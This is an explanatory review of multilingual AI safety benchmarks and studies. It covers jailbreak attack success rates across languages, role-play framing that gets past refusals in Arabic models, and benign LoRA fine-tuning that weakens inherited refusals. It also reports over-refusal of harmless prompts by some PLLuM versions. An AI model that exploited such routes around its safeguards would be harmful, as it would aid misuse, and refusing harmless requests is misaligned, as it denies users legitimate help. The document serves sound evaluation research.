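Good translation can't add local harms that were missing from the English test. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tried to fill this gap for Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore used the resulting benchmark to test SEA-LION. It contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, counting the English versions, in three subsets:

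- **General:** The team took 600 examples from three existing English tests, translated them by machine and had native speakers edit every translation.
- **In-the-wild:** Native speakers chose local topics such as festivals, food and taboos. For each, they wrote a safe prompt and a harmful one, in both their own language and English.
- **Content generation:** The team listed things people should not do in each country and used templates to turn them into English requests, for instance for a blog post encouraging the behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and professional translators produced the other versions.

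Four annotators labelled each content-generation example as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" covers cases that might upset some people without clearly harming anyone, and cases where the annotators reached no majority. For example, some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others did not. Just over half of the content-generation prompts were labelled sensitive.

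The main test measures whether a system recognises harmful text, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Tasawong and colleagues tested 9 general-purpose models and 11 guard models, and their results also include 4 commercial moderation services. They scored each system by the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. The AUPRC summarises the trade-off between the two across all flagging thresholds. A perfect system scores 100, and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of items that are harmful.

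The table gives prompt scores for four of the systems, first in English and then averaged across the Southeast Asian languages. The guessing scores are calculated from the published label counts.

| System | General | In-the-wild | Content generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 / 92.3 | 98.9 / 98.1 | 65.2 / 59.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 / 87.5 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 65.8 / 65.3 |
| SEA-LION v4 (Gemma-based) | 90.9 / 88.5 | 98.2 / 97.4 | 65.4 / 64.7 |
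| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| Guessing | 58 | 50 | 22 |

Across all the systems, scores on prompts in the general subset were 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. The gap was 6.1 points on in-the-wild prompts and 5.4 on content generation. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

All four systems in the table did better on prompts written by native speakers than on the general prompts, probably because the writers made the harmful versions obvious. The content-generation prompts, which require knowledge of what people in a country find unacceptable, were harder. Average scores on them were about 36 points below those on the general prompts, in English as well as in the regional languages, so poor translation can't be the main cause.

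That drop overstates the difficulty, because harmful prompts are much rarer in the content-generation subset and the guessing score is also 36 points lower there. The response scores are better evidence. When scoring responses, Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive items as harmful, which puts the guessing score at about 42 for the general subset and 38 for content generation. Average scores still fell by 21 points. The team also kept only requests that GPT-4o did not refuse, which probably removed some of the easiest cases.

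AI Singapore adapted SEA-LION from Gemma 3, and the two models scored almost the same, so regional training apparently did little for this skill by default. When the researchers told SEA-LION to consider local norms, its content-generation score for prompts rose by 7.3 points in the regional languages, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5. They attribute the gain to SEA-LION's regional training data. That is plausible, but they did not try the same instruction on Gemma 3, which might have improved just as much.

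Tasawong and colleagues also tested how assistants respond to the prompts. In the regional languages, Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 91.8% of general prompts but only 72.1% of in-the-wild ones. In English, the figures were 95.9% and 85.6%. These comparisons are shaky because different models judged the responses. One model judged responses to the general subset, another judged responses to cultural prompts in English, and Gemma 3 27B judged responses to cultural prompts in the regional languages, including its own. Some of the apparent gaps between languages may therefore be due to the change of judge.

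### Which languages and harms researchers test

This kind of work rarely covers Southeast Asian languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while Burmese, Tagalog and Nyanja appeared once each. Nyanja, also called Chichewa, is the language of one of the merged models from Microsoft's researchers.

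About 90% of the datasets in the review included at least one language from the best-resourced class, and only 7.7% included one with virtually no digital text. Dravidian languages, the family of Tamil and Telugu, appeared in fewer than 11%. Developers of a specialized model for a smaller language will often have no ready-made safety test. The review probably misses some single-language tests because it reports excluding papers on only one language, although it still counts ten datasets that cover just one.

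Toxicity, meaning offensive or hateful language, was the most common subject. Crime, discrimination and mental health were also common. Studies used between one and 44 categories of harm and often used the same name for different harms, so attack success rates from two tests are rarely comparable. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly included adversarial prompts such as jailbreaks, even though safeguards were weakest against these prompts in the institutes' exercise.

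Many studies relied entirely on machine translation to build their datasets. Of the 42 studies, 26 used no human evaluation, and more than half used language models as judges. The published research therefore depends heavily on machine translation and automated scoring, the two steps that caused the institutes so much trouble.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that small models tuned for one language often do better on safety than larger multilingual ones. This is encouraging for specialized models, but the finding draws on studies that used different tests and kinds of tuning. Some of the small models may have had safety training in their language, which many national models lack.

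### Dialect, romanized text and mixed languages

Standard tests mostly use formal, correctly spelled text in a single language, but many people don't write that way. The institutes' Farsi prompts were formal, for example, although Farsi speakers may well chat with an assistant in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Telugu speakers online often mix in English or Hindi words and switch between scripts.

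These differences could matter for safety because, as with Tamil in Latin letters, they change the tokens a model receives. A model that learned to refuse requests in one form may not recognise them as easily in another. ASR could rise if unfamiliar spelling weakens refusals, or fall if it stops the model from understanding the request.

There is little evidence on how safety varies across dialects, romanized text and mixed languages. The Frontier Model Forum lists all three as weak points and recommends separate results for each dialect or script where relevant, but it gives no measurements. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to combine regional varieties of the same language because many papers don't specify which variety they tested.

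The institutes' Cantonese test comes closest. Cantonese is a language, not a dialect of Mandarin, but it poses a similar problem because people speak it more than they write it, it has no standard spelling, and models confuse it with Mandarin. A native speaker corrected machine translations of the prompts into the Hong Kong variety. One model answered entirely in English 50% of the time, entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin 7% of the time. For the other model, the figures were 3%, 43% and 42%.

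The annotator found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in how often the models gave unacceptable answers. But the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese, so this result is only weak evidence that safety would carry over to a specialized model that does.

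## Tests of language-specialized assistants

Studies of multilingual jailbreaks have mostly tested general-purpose models. In *Além da Distância Linguística* (2026), Silva and Westphall, of the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil, tested eight assistants built for Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian. They sent each assistant the same harmful requests in thirteen languages. The choice of model predicted unsafe answers far better than how closely the prompt's language resembled the model's target language.

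### Eight assistants and three hypotheses

Silva and Westphall chose two assistants for each target language, one they expected to be weaker on safety and one they expected to be stronger. They made these predictions before the analysis, using the developers' documentation. The model they labeled weaker in each pair was older or had less documented safety training. The prediction for Swedish turned out to be wrong.

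They also fixed three hypotheses in advance:

1. The attack success rate (ASR) rises as the language of the prompt gets more distant from the model's target language.
2. ASR is lower in languages that the model handles better.
3. Distance is still the stronger and more stable predictor when a statistical model includes both.

The first was a reasonable guess because earlier research had linked greater linguistic distance to weaker cross-lingual transfer on harmless tasks. Silva and Westphall took their distances from URIEL+, a database of language features. On its scale, Swedish is 0.25 from Danish and 0.60 from Swahili.

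To measure skill they used Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with the same questions in many languages, and combined two results for each model and language:

skill = ½ · z(accuracy) + ½ · z(consistency)

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. Consistency is the share it answers the same way as in its target language. The z means that each is in standard deviations above or below its average. The paper calls this measure "post-training specialization", but a reading test can't show at what stage a model learned a language, so "skill" is a better name.

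### From prompt to score

The prompts came from StrongREJECT, an English test of how models respond to harmful requests. A machine translation model, NLLB-200, translated them into the other languages. Each prompt was a single message, and only its language changed. The study measures how well models refuse the same requests in different languages, but provides little evidence about attacks that span several messages or adapt to the model's answers.

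An automatic check flagged 148 translations as doubtful, and a language model reviewed them and rejected 48. Of those rejected, 20 were in Finnish and 10 in Ukrainian. Each assistant received the remaining prompts at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token every time.

NLLB-200 then translated the answers into English, and StrongREJECT's judge model scored each one from 0 to 1. Refusals and useless answers score 0, while specific, convincing help with the harmful request scores close to 1. Silva and Westphall counted every answer that scored above 0 as unsafe.

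The full dataset has 36,189 rows, or 4,021 for each of nine models. The ninth is Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta that served as a reference and was not part of the main statistical analysis. The 4,021 rows per model imply 313 prompts in each of the thirteen languages, minus the 48 rejected translations.

### Large differences between models

The table gives each model's ASR as a percentage. Silva and Westphall expected the first model in each pair to be weaker.

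| Target language | Model | Target language ASR | Other twelve languages | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Sagui-7B | 92.0 | 60.4 | 98 | 9 |
| Portuguese | Sabiá-3 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 1 | 36 |
| Italian | LLaMAntino-2 | 67.1 | 49.6 | 65 | 3 |
| Italian | LLaMAntino-3-ANITA | 8.3 | 10.6 | 1 | 41 |
| Swedish | GPT-SW3 | 59.4 | 24.0 | 73 | 3 |
| Swedish | AI Sweden Llama-3 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 72 | 9 |
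| Bulgarian | BgGPT-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 94 | 13 |
| Bulgarian | BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 10.8 | 11 | 18 |

In three of the pairs, the stronger model was much safer in its target language. Sagui-7B gave unsafe answers to Portuguese prompts 17 times as often as Sabiá-3, and BgGPT-7B gave unsafe answers to Bulgarian prompts 10 times as often as its successor. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

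The three safest models also kept most of their refusals outside their target language, with an ASR only about two or three points higher across the other twelve languages combined. The other five had a lower ASR outside their target language, but this probably reflects weaker language skills more than better refusals.

Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, had an ASR of 10% in Portuguese, 6% in Italian, 7% in Swedish and 20% in Bulgarian. Sabiá-3 and BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B did better in their own languages, and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA did slightly worse. A specialized model can therefore be at least as safe in its own language as a decent general-purpose one, although five of the eight were much less safe.

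AI Sweden's Llama-3 assistant, the Swedish model that should have been safer, was one of those five. It gave unsafe answers to 72.6% of Swedish prompts, compared with 59.4% for the older GPT-SW3. It also did worse in Danish (69% against 46%) and Norwegian (69% against 52%). GPT-SW3's rates were 5% or less in Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Arabic, but this may be because it understood the prompts badly, since it needs more than three times as many tokens for prompts in those languages as in Swedish.

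In English, the AI Sweden model had an ASR of 72% and LLaMAntino-3-ANITA had an ASR of 1%, although both are 8-billion-parameter models derived from Llama 3. A tester could not have predicted this difference from the parent family alone. One developer may have started from Meta's base model and the other from its finished assistant, but Silva and Westphall don't report which version either developer used.

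### The Swahili exception

In all four pairs, the supposedly stronger model had the higher ASR in Swahili. LLaMAntino-3-ANITA gave unsafe answers to 41% of Swahili prompts, compared with 3% for LLaMAntino-2, although the older model was far less safe in Italian.

Across the languages other than Italian, the study counts 49.6% of LLaMAntino-2's answers as unsafe and 49.9% as refusals, leaving 0.5% for everything else. Even if all of those remaining answers were in Swahili, the study would have counted about 90% of the model's Swahili answers as refusals, while the model answered most of the English prompts. LLaMAntino-2 almost certainly didn't learn to refuse in Swahili. Much more likely, it wrote nonsense that the judge recorded as refusals. If so, the study's refusal rates don't distinguish models that decline a request from models that fail to understand it.

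The newer models are probably capable enough in Swahili to give a usable answer but detect harmful requests less reliably than in better-resourced languages. Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% in English and 39% in Swahili, so specialization is not needed to explain it. The problem was milder in Finnish, where the ASR was 16% for LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B.

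The exact rates are uncertain because Silva and Westphall had doubts about the translations in both languages. But a developer who tested one of the safer models only in its target language and English would have missed the problem.

### Distance, skill and unsafe answers

Silva and Westphall tested their hypotheses with a mixed-effects logistic model, which estimates the probability p that an answer is unsafe:

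ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + d(model) + b₁ · distance + b₂ · skill + u(prompt) + u(language)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an answer is unsafe divided by the probability that it isn't. The terms a and d set a separate starting level for each model. The two u terms are random effects, which allow for some prompts and some languages being riskier than others for every model. Both predictors are measured in standard deviations, so b₁ and b₂ are the effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor, with everything else held constant.

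Raising e to the power of b gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. The ratio was 0.890 for distance and 3.110 for skill. An answer with a 20% chance of being unsafe, for example, has odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.

| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.890 | 0.2225 | 18.2% |
| Skill | 3.110 | 0.7775 | 43.7% |

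The first hypothesis predicted an odds ratio above 1 for distance, and the second predicted an odds ratio below 1 for skill. Both were wrong. The third was also wrong, because skill was the stronger predictor. Distance still had a slightly negative effect when Silva and Westphall controlled for how many extra tokens each language needs.

The correlation between distance and ASR was negative for five individual models and positive for Sabiá-3, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B. Silva and Westphall also required both models in a pair to have slopes with the same sign, and only the Swedish pair met this condition. The paper's conclusion describes that sign as the expected one, but both Swedish slopes were negative, the opposite of the prediction.

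Better comprehension can raise ASR by itself, so the skill result does not necessarily mean that teaching a model a language makes it more dangerous. The effect is largest in models that rarely refuse. Suppose a model complies with 90% of the harmful requests it understands. If it understands 20% of the prompts in one language and 80% in another, its ASR will be 18% in the first and 72% in the second. For a model that complies with only 10% of the requests it understands, the same difference in comprehension would raise ASR from 2% to 8%.

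The results for individual models fit this explanation fairly well. In the five models with high ASRs, greater skill correlated with more unsafe answers, with coefficients between 0.59 and 0.86. In the three safest, the correlation was negative, at −0.67 for Sabiá-3, −0.33 for LLaMAntino-3-ANITA and close to zero for BgGPT-Gemma-2-9B. The negative correlations make sense if a model that has learned to refuse needs to understand a request to recognise it as harmful. A single odds ratio for all eight models does not show this difference between the two groups.

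The study's measure of skill may also inflate the odds ratio. Consistency is always 100% in a model's target language, the one its developer trained it to answer in, because the study compares those answers with themselves. Skill scores are therefore bound to be high in that language, where several of the weaker models also had some of their highest ASRs. Part of the apparent effect of skill could come from training in the target language.

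The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for the skill odds ratio, 2.75 to 3.52, is narrower than the data justify. Distance and skill have only one value for each combination of model and language, and eight models and thirteen languages give 104 combinations. The hundreds of prompts within a combination are not independent tests of either predictor, and the formula has no term to account for this. When Silva and Westphall analysed the weaker and stronger models separately, the skill odds ratio was 1.40 for the weaker group and 2.03 for the stronger one, both well below the interval for all eight.

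### How far the results hold

Counting every score above 0 as unsafe, however slightly helpful the answer, doesn't seem to have exaggerated the danger much. Dividing a model's mean score by its ASR gives the average score of its unsafe answers, which was between about 0.52 and 0.71 outside the target languages. Mean score and ASR also rank the eight models in the same order. A stricter threshold would lower the rates but probably not change which models look safe.

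The comparison within pairs is a weaker basis for conclusions about training. The two models in a pair can differ in parent, size, training data and post-training at once, so the study can't show which of these made Sabiá-3 safer than Sagui-7B. Sabiá-3 is also available only through its developer's online service, so although Silva and Westphall found no blocked requests, they couldn't rule out that a hidden filter contributed to its refusals. They also didn't test each model's own parent, so they can't say whether adaptation weakened any refusals.

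Automatic translation and scoring add errors that vary by language. StrongREJECT's judge was checked against 1,361 human-labelled answers, but its agreement with humans there doesn't guarantee that it can accurately score machine translations from Finnish or Swahili. These errors matter more for small differences between languages than for large gaps like the one between 92.0% and 5.4% in Portuguese.

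Most of the assistants date from 2023 and 2024. Their successors may refuse harmful requests more reliably, so the individual scores are a poor guide to today's models. The study also included no harmless requests, so its results don't show whether the safest assistants refuse too much.

### PLLuM and its general-purpose counterparts

Tests in Polish, Thai and Arabic all indicate that specialization alone doesn't determine how safe a model is. The Polish results are the most informative because they come from versions of the same specialized model. PLLuM is a family of models from a consortium of Polish research institutions, with funding from the digital ministry. In *PLLuM*, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) compared its "instruct" and "chat" versions with assistants from the general-purpose model families they built it on. The chat versions had additional training on preferences between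 answers, including answers to adversarial prompts.

The team used 18,656 harmful prompts, with ten attack techniques and Polish features such as slang, dialect and typing errors. They used Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, to judge the answers, and also measured how often each model refused 9,724 harmless prompts. Results are percentages.

| Parent family | ASR: general assistant | ASR: PLLuM instruct | ASR: PLLuM chat | Harmless prompts refused: general | Harmless prompts refused: PLLuM chat |
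|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 21.85 | 77.61 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 3.31 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.86 | 70.63 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.66 | 78.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 5.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.27 | 70.69 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 5.22 |

Both the instruct and chat versions specialize in Polish, but the instruct versions were far less safe than the general assistants, while the chat versions were far safer. Comparing only one version with a general assistant could therefore have suggested either that specialization reduces safety or that it improves it. The most likely reason for the difference is the chat versions' additional training, and Kocoń and colleagues credit the adversarial part of it.

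The team may have started from base models, which rarely refuse, so the high attack success rates (ASRs) of the instruct versions don't show that training on Polish reduced refusals. The instruct versions also refused at most 1.2% of harmless prompts. Kocoń and colleagues write that PLLuM models consistently have ASRs below 1.5%, but only the chat versions do, so anyone who downloads PLLuM needs to check which version they are getting.

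The Mixtral-based chat version was safer than the general assistant but refused more harmless requests, about 87 of every 1,000 compared with 6. Users of a public-service chatbot, one of PLLuM's intended uses, would probably notice this. The Mistral Nemo version achieved a similar ASR while refusing only 33 per 1,000, so a model can be similarly safe with far fewer of these refusals.

The developers reported these results for their own models, using test prompts they also created, so an ASR of about 1% may be optimistic. If the attacks in the training data resembled those in the test, the models could do worse against unfamiliar ones. Llama Guard may also miss unsafe answers in Polish, but this could explain a gap of 70 points or more only if its errors differed greatly between two versions of the same model.

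A good safety score in English does not guarantee a good score in another language. On newly generated prompts, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant had an ASR of 0.32% in English and 24.27% in Polish. The team wrote the two sets of prompts independently, so one could have been harder. However, Mistral Nemo's ASR was higher in English (28.73%) than in Polish (23.15%), so harder Polish prompts can't easily explain both results.

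### Thai models and their parents

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of adaptation itself across several model families. It gave 1,954 harmful Thai prompts to 24 models, including general-purpose assistants and versions adapted to Thai or to Southeast Asian languages. About half of the prompts concerned Thai culture or circumstances. Most of the rest were translated from an English test and then corrected by native speakers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and the ASR is the average of their verdicts.

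The adapted models had no consistent advantage or disadvantage compared with their general-purpose counterparts. Ukarapol and colleagues suspect the result depends on the data used for adaptation, especially whether it includes safety examples and leaves out harmful material. Their explanation is plausible and fits the Polish results, but they didn't vary the data to test it.

Two other patterns were clearer. Prompts about Thai matters succeeded more often than general ones, and larger models were safer than smaller ones from the same family. But SeaLLMs-v3-7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, was about as safe as the commercial models despite having only 7 billion parameters.

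The test may favour Typhoon 2, one of the Thai families and a predecessor of Typhoon-S. Four of the 24 models were versions of Typhoon 2, and about 19% of the prompts came from a dataset that SCB 10X had used in Typhoon 2's safety training. One of the study's authors also worked at SCB 10X at the time. A model that has seen a prompt in training may refuse it without being safer in general, so a fair comparison of Typhoon 2 with its Llama parents would leave out the prompts from that dataset.

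The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.974, although Gemini generally labeled fewer answers unsafe. Their agreement supports the ranking more than the exact rates, since both could make the same mistakes in Thai. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure excessive refusals.

### Arabic models beside Claude and GPT-4o

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 801 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and had people judge every answer. Experts wrote the prompts to draw out the most harmful answers possible, so high failure rates are to be expected.

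Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, gave safe answers to 68% of the prompts. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter Arabic model from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, came second with 58%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 54%. Specialized models were therefore not consistently better or worse than general ones. With 801 prompts, the 4-point gap between ALLaM and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, but ALLaM still did about as well as GPT-4o despite its small size.

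Other Arabic models had serious weaknesses. Jais 30B gave safe answers to only 26% of undisguised harmful requests. Mistral's Saba and Cohere's Command R 7B Arabic did worst on prompts about weapons. ALLaM gave unsafe answers to 70% of prompts that framed a harmful request as a story or role-play. Abed and colleagues did not test the models that the specialized ones were adapted from, and ALLaM's developers trained it from scratch, so these results are weak evidence of how adaptation affects refusals.

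The tests do show how much the judge matters. When Abed and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the same kind of answers, it caught only about 22% of those that people had marked unsafe. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a newer Jais model, reports the opposite problem on a different test. GPT-4o wrongly flagged many acceptable Arabic answers as unsafe, which led the team to change one of the judge's scoring questions.

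Specialized Arabic models are not always safer in Arabic than in English. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks on ALLaM succeeded about equally often in the two languages. For Jais-70B, attacks meant to elicit offensive content succeeded less often in Arabic (58.9%) than in English (76.7%), but those meant to elicit harmful content succeeded slightly more often in Arabic (65.8% against 61.6%). With both models and both kinds of content combined, the difference between languages was small enough to be due to chance.

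Most Arabic speakers use a regional dialect in everyday conversation, so a model's safety score in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language, may not apply to how they speak. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) put 8,270 harmful prompts into Modern Standard Arabic and five regional dialects, including Egyptian and Moroccan, and tested Arabic models such as Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1. The models' safety ranking stayed roughly the same across these varieties, but a model's score in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become more or less safe in a dialect.

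## What harmless tuning in another language does to refusals

A specialized model usually differs from its parent in more than language, so comparing the finished assistants rarely shows how the new training affected inherited refusals. A cleaner experiment is to train one assistant on harmless material and give it the same harmful requests before and after. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this in English with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They found that training on ordinary, harmless example answers could weaken refusals, though less than training on harmful ones did. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models tuned on mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

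Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to nine languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. Harmless tuning made some models much more willing to help with harmful requests and others less willing, and tests in English poorly predicted how the models behaved in the tuning language.

### How LoRA changes a model

Hawkins and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the same method that Locai Labs used for Jupiter-N. A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. To process text, it repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead kept W₀ fixed and trained two much smaller matrices, A and B, to correct its output:

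h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

Here h is the corrected output. A compresses x into a list of r numbers, and B expands that list back to full size. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r set to 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like its parent until training begins.

The developer chooses α, and the ratio α/r scales the correction. Raising α has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate. After training, the developer can add the correction to W₀ permanently, which leaves a model of the same size and speed as the parent. Training few weights limits the kinds of change possible, but the model's behaviour can still change greatly.

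### 357 models and 440 harmful requests

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the original training data, 1,000 English prompts and answers, using the public Dolly collection as a seed. Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand that none dealt with safety or harmful subjects. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. All nine versions have nearly the same content, so differences between the tuned models should come mainly from the language or the quality of the translation.

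The team tuned six assistants: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They tuned each one separately in each of the nine languages, with three random seeds and either one or three passes through the data, which produced 324 tuned models. The six originals and 27 models with gentler or otherwise comparable settings bring the total to 357.

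The safety test used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Google Translate produced the eight non-English versions, and native speakers checked every request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. Each tuned model received the requests in English and in its tuning language. A translation model translated the non-English answers into English, and a judge model based on Mistral 7B decided whether each answer complied with the request. The compliance rate is the share of answers that did. It is close to an attack success rate (ASR), but it counts compliant answers whether or not they are useful, and those from a model this small may not be of much use.

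### Results by model

The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for the smallest model in each family after one pass through the data. "Standard" means an α/r of 8, and "gentle" means an α/r of 2.

| Model and tuning language | English: before | English: gentle | English: standard | Tuning language: before | Tuning language: gentle | Tuning language: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
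| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
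| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Harmless tuning weakened refusals most in Gemma-3-1B. With standard settings, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose sharply, often doubling, in both English and the tuning language for every language except Irish. The Irish exception means little, because native speakers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

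Tuning the larger Gemma model, Gemma-3-4B, in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, and tuning it in other languages generally lowered its English compliance. But tuning in those other languages sharply raised compliance in the language used. The Portuguese version complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original had. A developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

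The Llama models showed a different pattern, with both sizes becoming more compliant in English whichever language they were tuned in. Results in the tuning language were mixed, and the 3-billion-parameter model became more compliant only in English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

Qwen3-0.6B seemed to become more cautious. Before tuning, it complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests, far more than the small Gemma and Llama models. It then complied less in both test languages after every tuning except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless requests. Qwen3-4B also tended to comply less with harmful requests after tuning.

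Hawkins and colleagues say that tuning in other languages has a larger effect than tuning in English. In two thirds of cases, compliance in the tuning language grew by a larger factor than compliance in English did after English tuning. However, most models started from lower compliance rates outside English, so comparing factors exaggerates the difference. Hindi tuning multiplied Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi by 2.5, while English tuning multiplied its compliance in English by 2.2. But compliance rose by more percentage points in English (35) than in Hindi (25).

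The starting rates may also be low partly because the models failed to understand some of the requests. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned models may have become better at the language. That could account for part of the increase, but 1,000 examples are very few to teach a model much Portuguese, which Gemma 3 already supports. Bad translation of the answers is also unlikely to explain the Portuguese increase, since reviewers found 94% of a sample of those answers accurately translated. The figure was only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

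Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, argue that safety-related information in a multilingual model is language-agnostic. That is hard to reconcile with harmless tuning that makes a model refuse more often in one language and less often in another. Part of the mechanism may well be shared across languages, but something specific to each language must also affect whether the model refuses.

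### Did the models just get worse?

Tuning might have weakened refusals by damaging the models in general. Hawkins and colleagues checked for this damage with TinyMMLU, a shortened general-knowledge test, along with perplexity and a set of harmless requests.

The knowledge scores had no consistent relationship with safety. In Gemma-3-1B, versions with higher scores also complied more with harmful requests, while Llama-3.2-1B became more compliant as its scores fell. For the other models, except Llama-3.2-3B, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or improved. No model's perplexity on English text got noticeably worse. In the tuning languages, perplexity stood out only for the Irish versions, where it fell for Gemma and Qwen but rose for Llama.

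After tuning, Gemma-3-1B answered about as many harmless requests as before, so its compliance rose only on harmful ones. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was deteriorating rather than becoming more cautious. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions did not reflect this, so a developer who relied on them would probably have missed it.

Results from longer training support this reading. Three passes through the data often changed compliance in English very little but reduced it in some of the tuning languages. After five passes, tested in only a few settings, compliance frequently fell to zero. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in the models' abilities.

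In the two 1-billion-parameter models, compliance in the tuning language rose more for languages with more text available online, with rank correlations of 0.70 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama. The relationship was not statistically significant in the other four models, or in any model when tested in English. With nine languages per model, these correlations are suggestive at best.

### Changes inside the models

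To look for a cause, the team compared how each model represented harmful and harmless requests internally. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The team took 44 harmful and 44 harmless prompts, all in English, and used the hidden state at the last token of each to calculate a "safety direction":

v = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

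They then subtracted the original model's v from the tuned model's, using a layer about 80% of the way through each model. If hidden states had only two numbers and v changed from (2, 0) to (1, 1), the change would be (−1, 1), with a length of about 1.4. Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the team reduced the changes to the two dimensions in which the tuned models varied most and measured the distance in those dimensions.

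Larger internal changes tended to go with smaller changes in refusals, the reverse of what one would expect. In five of the six models, English tuning moved the safety direction furthest, but the English-tuned version often stayed closest to the original compliance rate. Tuning in other languages usually moved the direction less but changed behaviour more. Small movements went with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and with more compliance in both Llama models. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B had no consistent pattern.

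Hawkins and colleagues suggest that small movements leave a model uncertain about a request, and that each architecture defaults to either refusing or complying. The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Each model contributes only nine languages, so English, which moved furthest, could strongly influence the trend. The prompts were in English, so it is unsurprising that training on English changed their representations most. The model families differ in training data and post-training as well as architecture, and any of these could determine the default.

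### Gentler settings and larger models

The standard settings were strong so that the models would change despite the small amount of data. With α/r reduced from 8 to 2, most of the effects shrank but did not disappear. After Portuguese tuning, for example, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English rose by 6.6 points instead of 41.8, but its compliance in Portuguese still rose by 24.8 points. Gentler tuning therefore protected the model's English refusals much better than its Portuguese ones.

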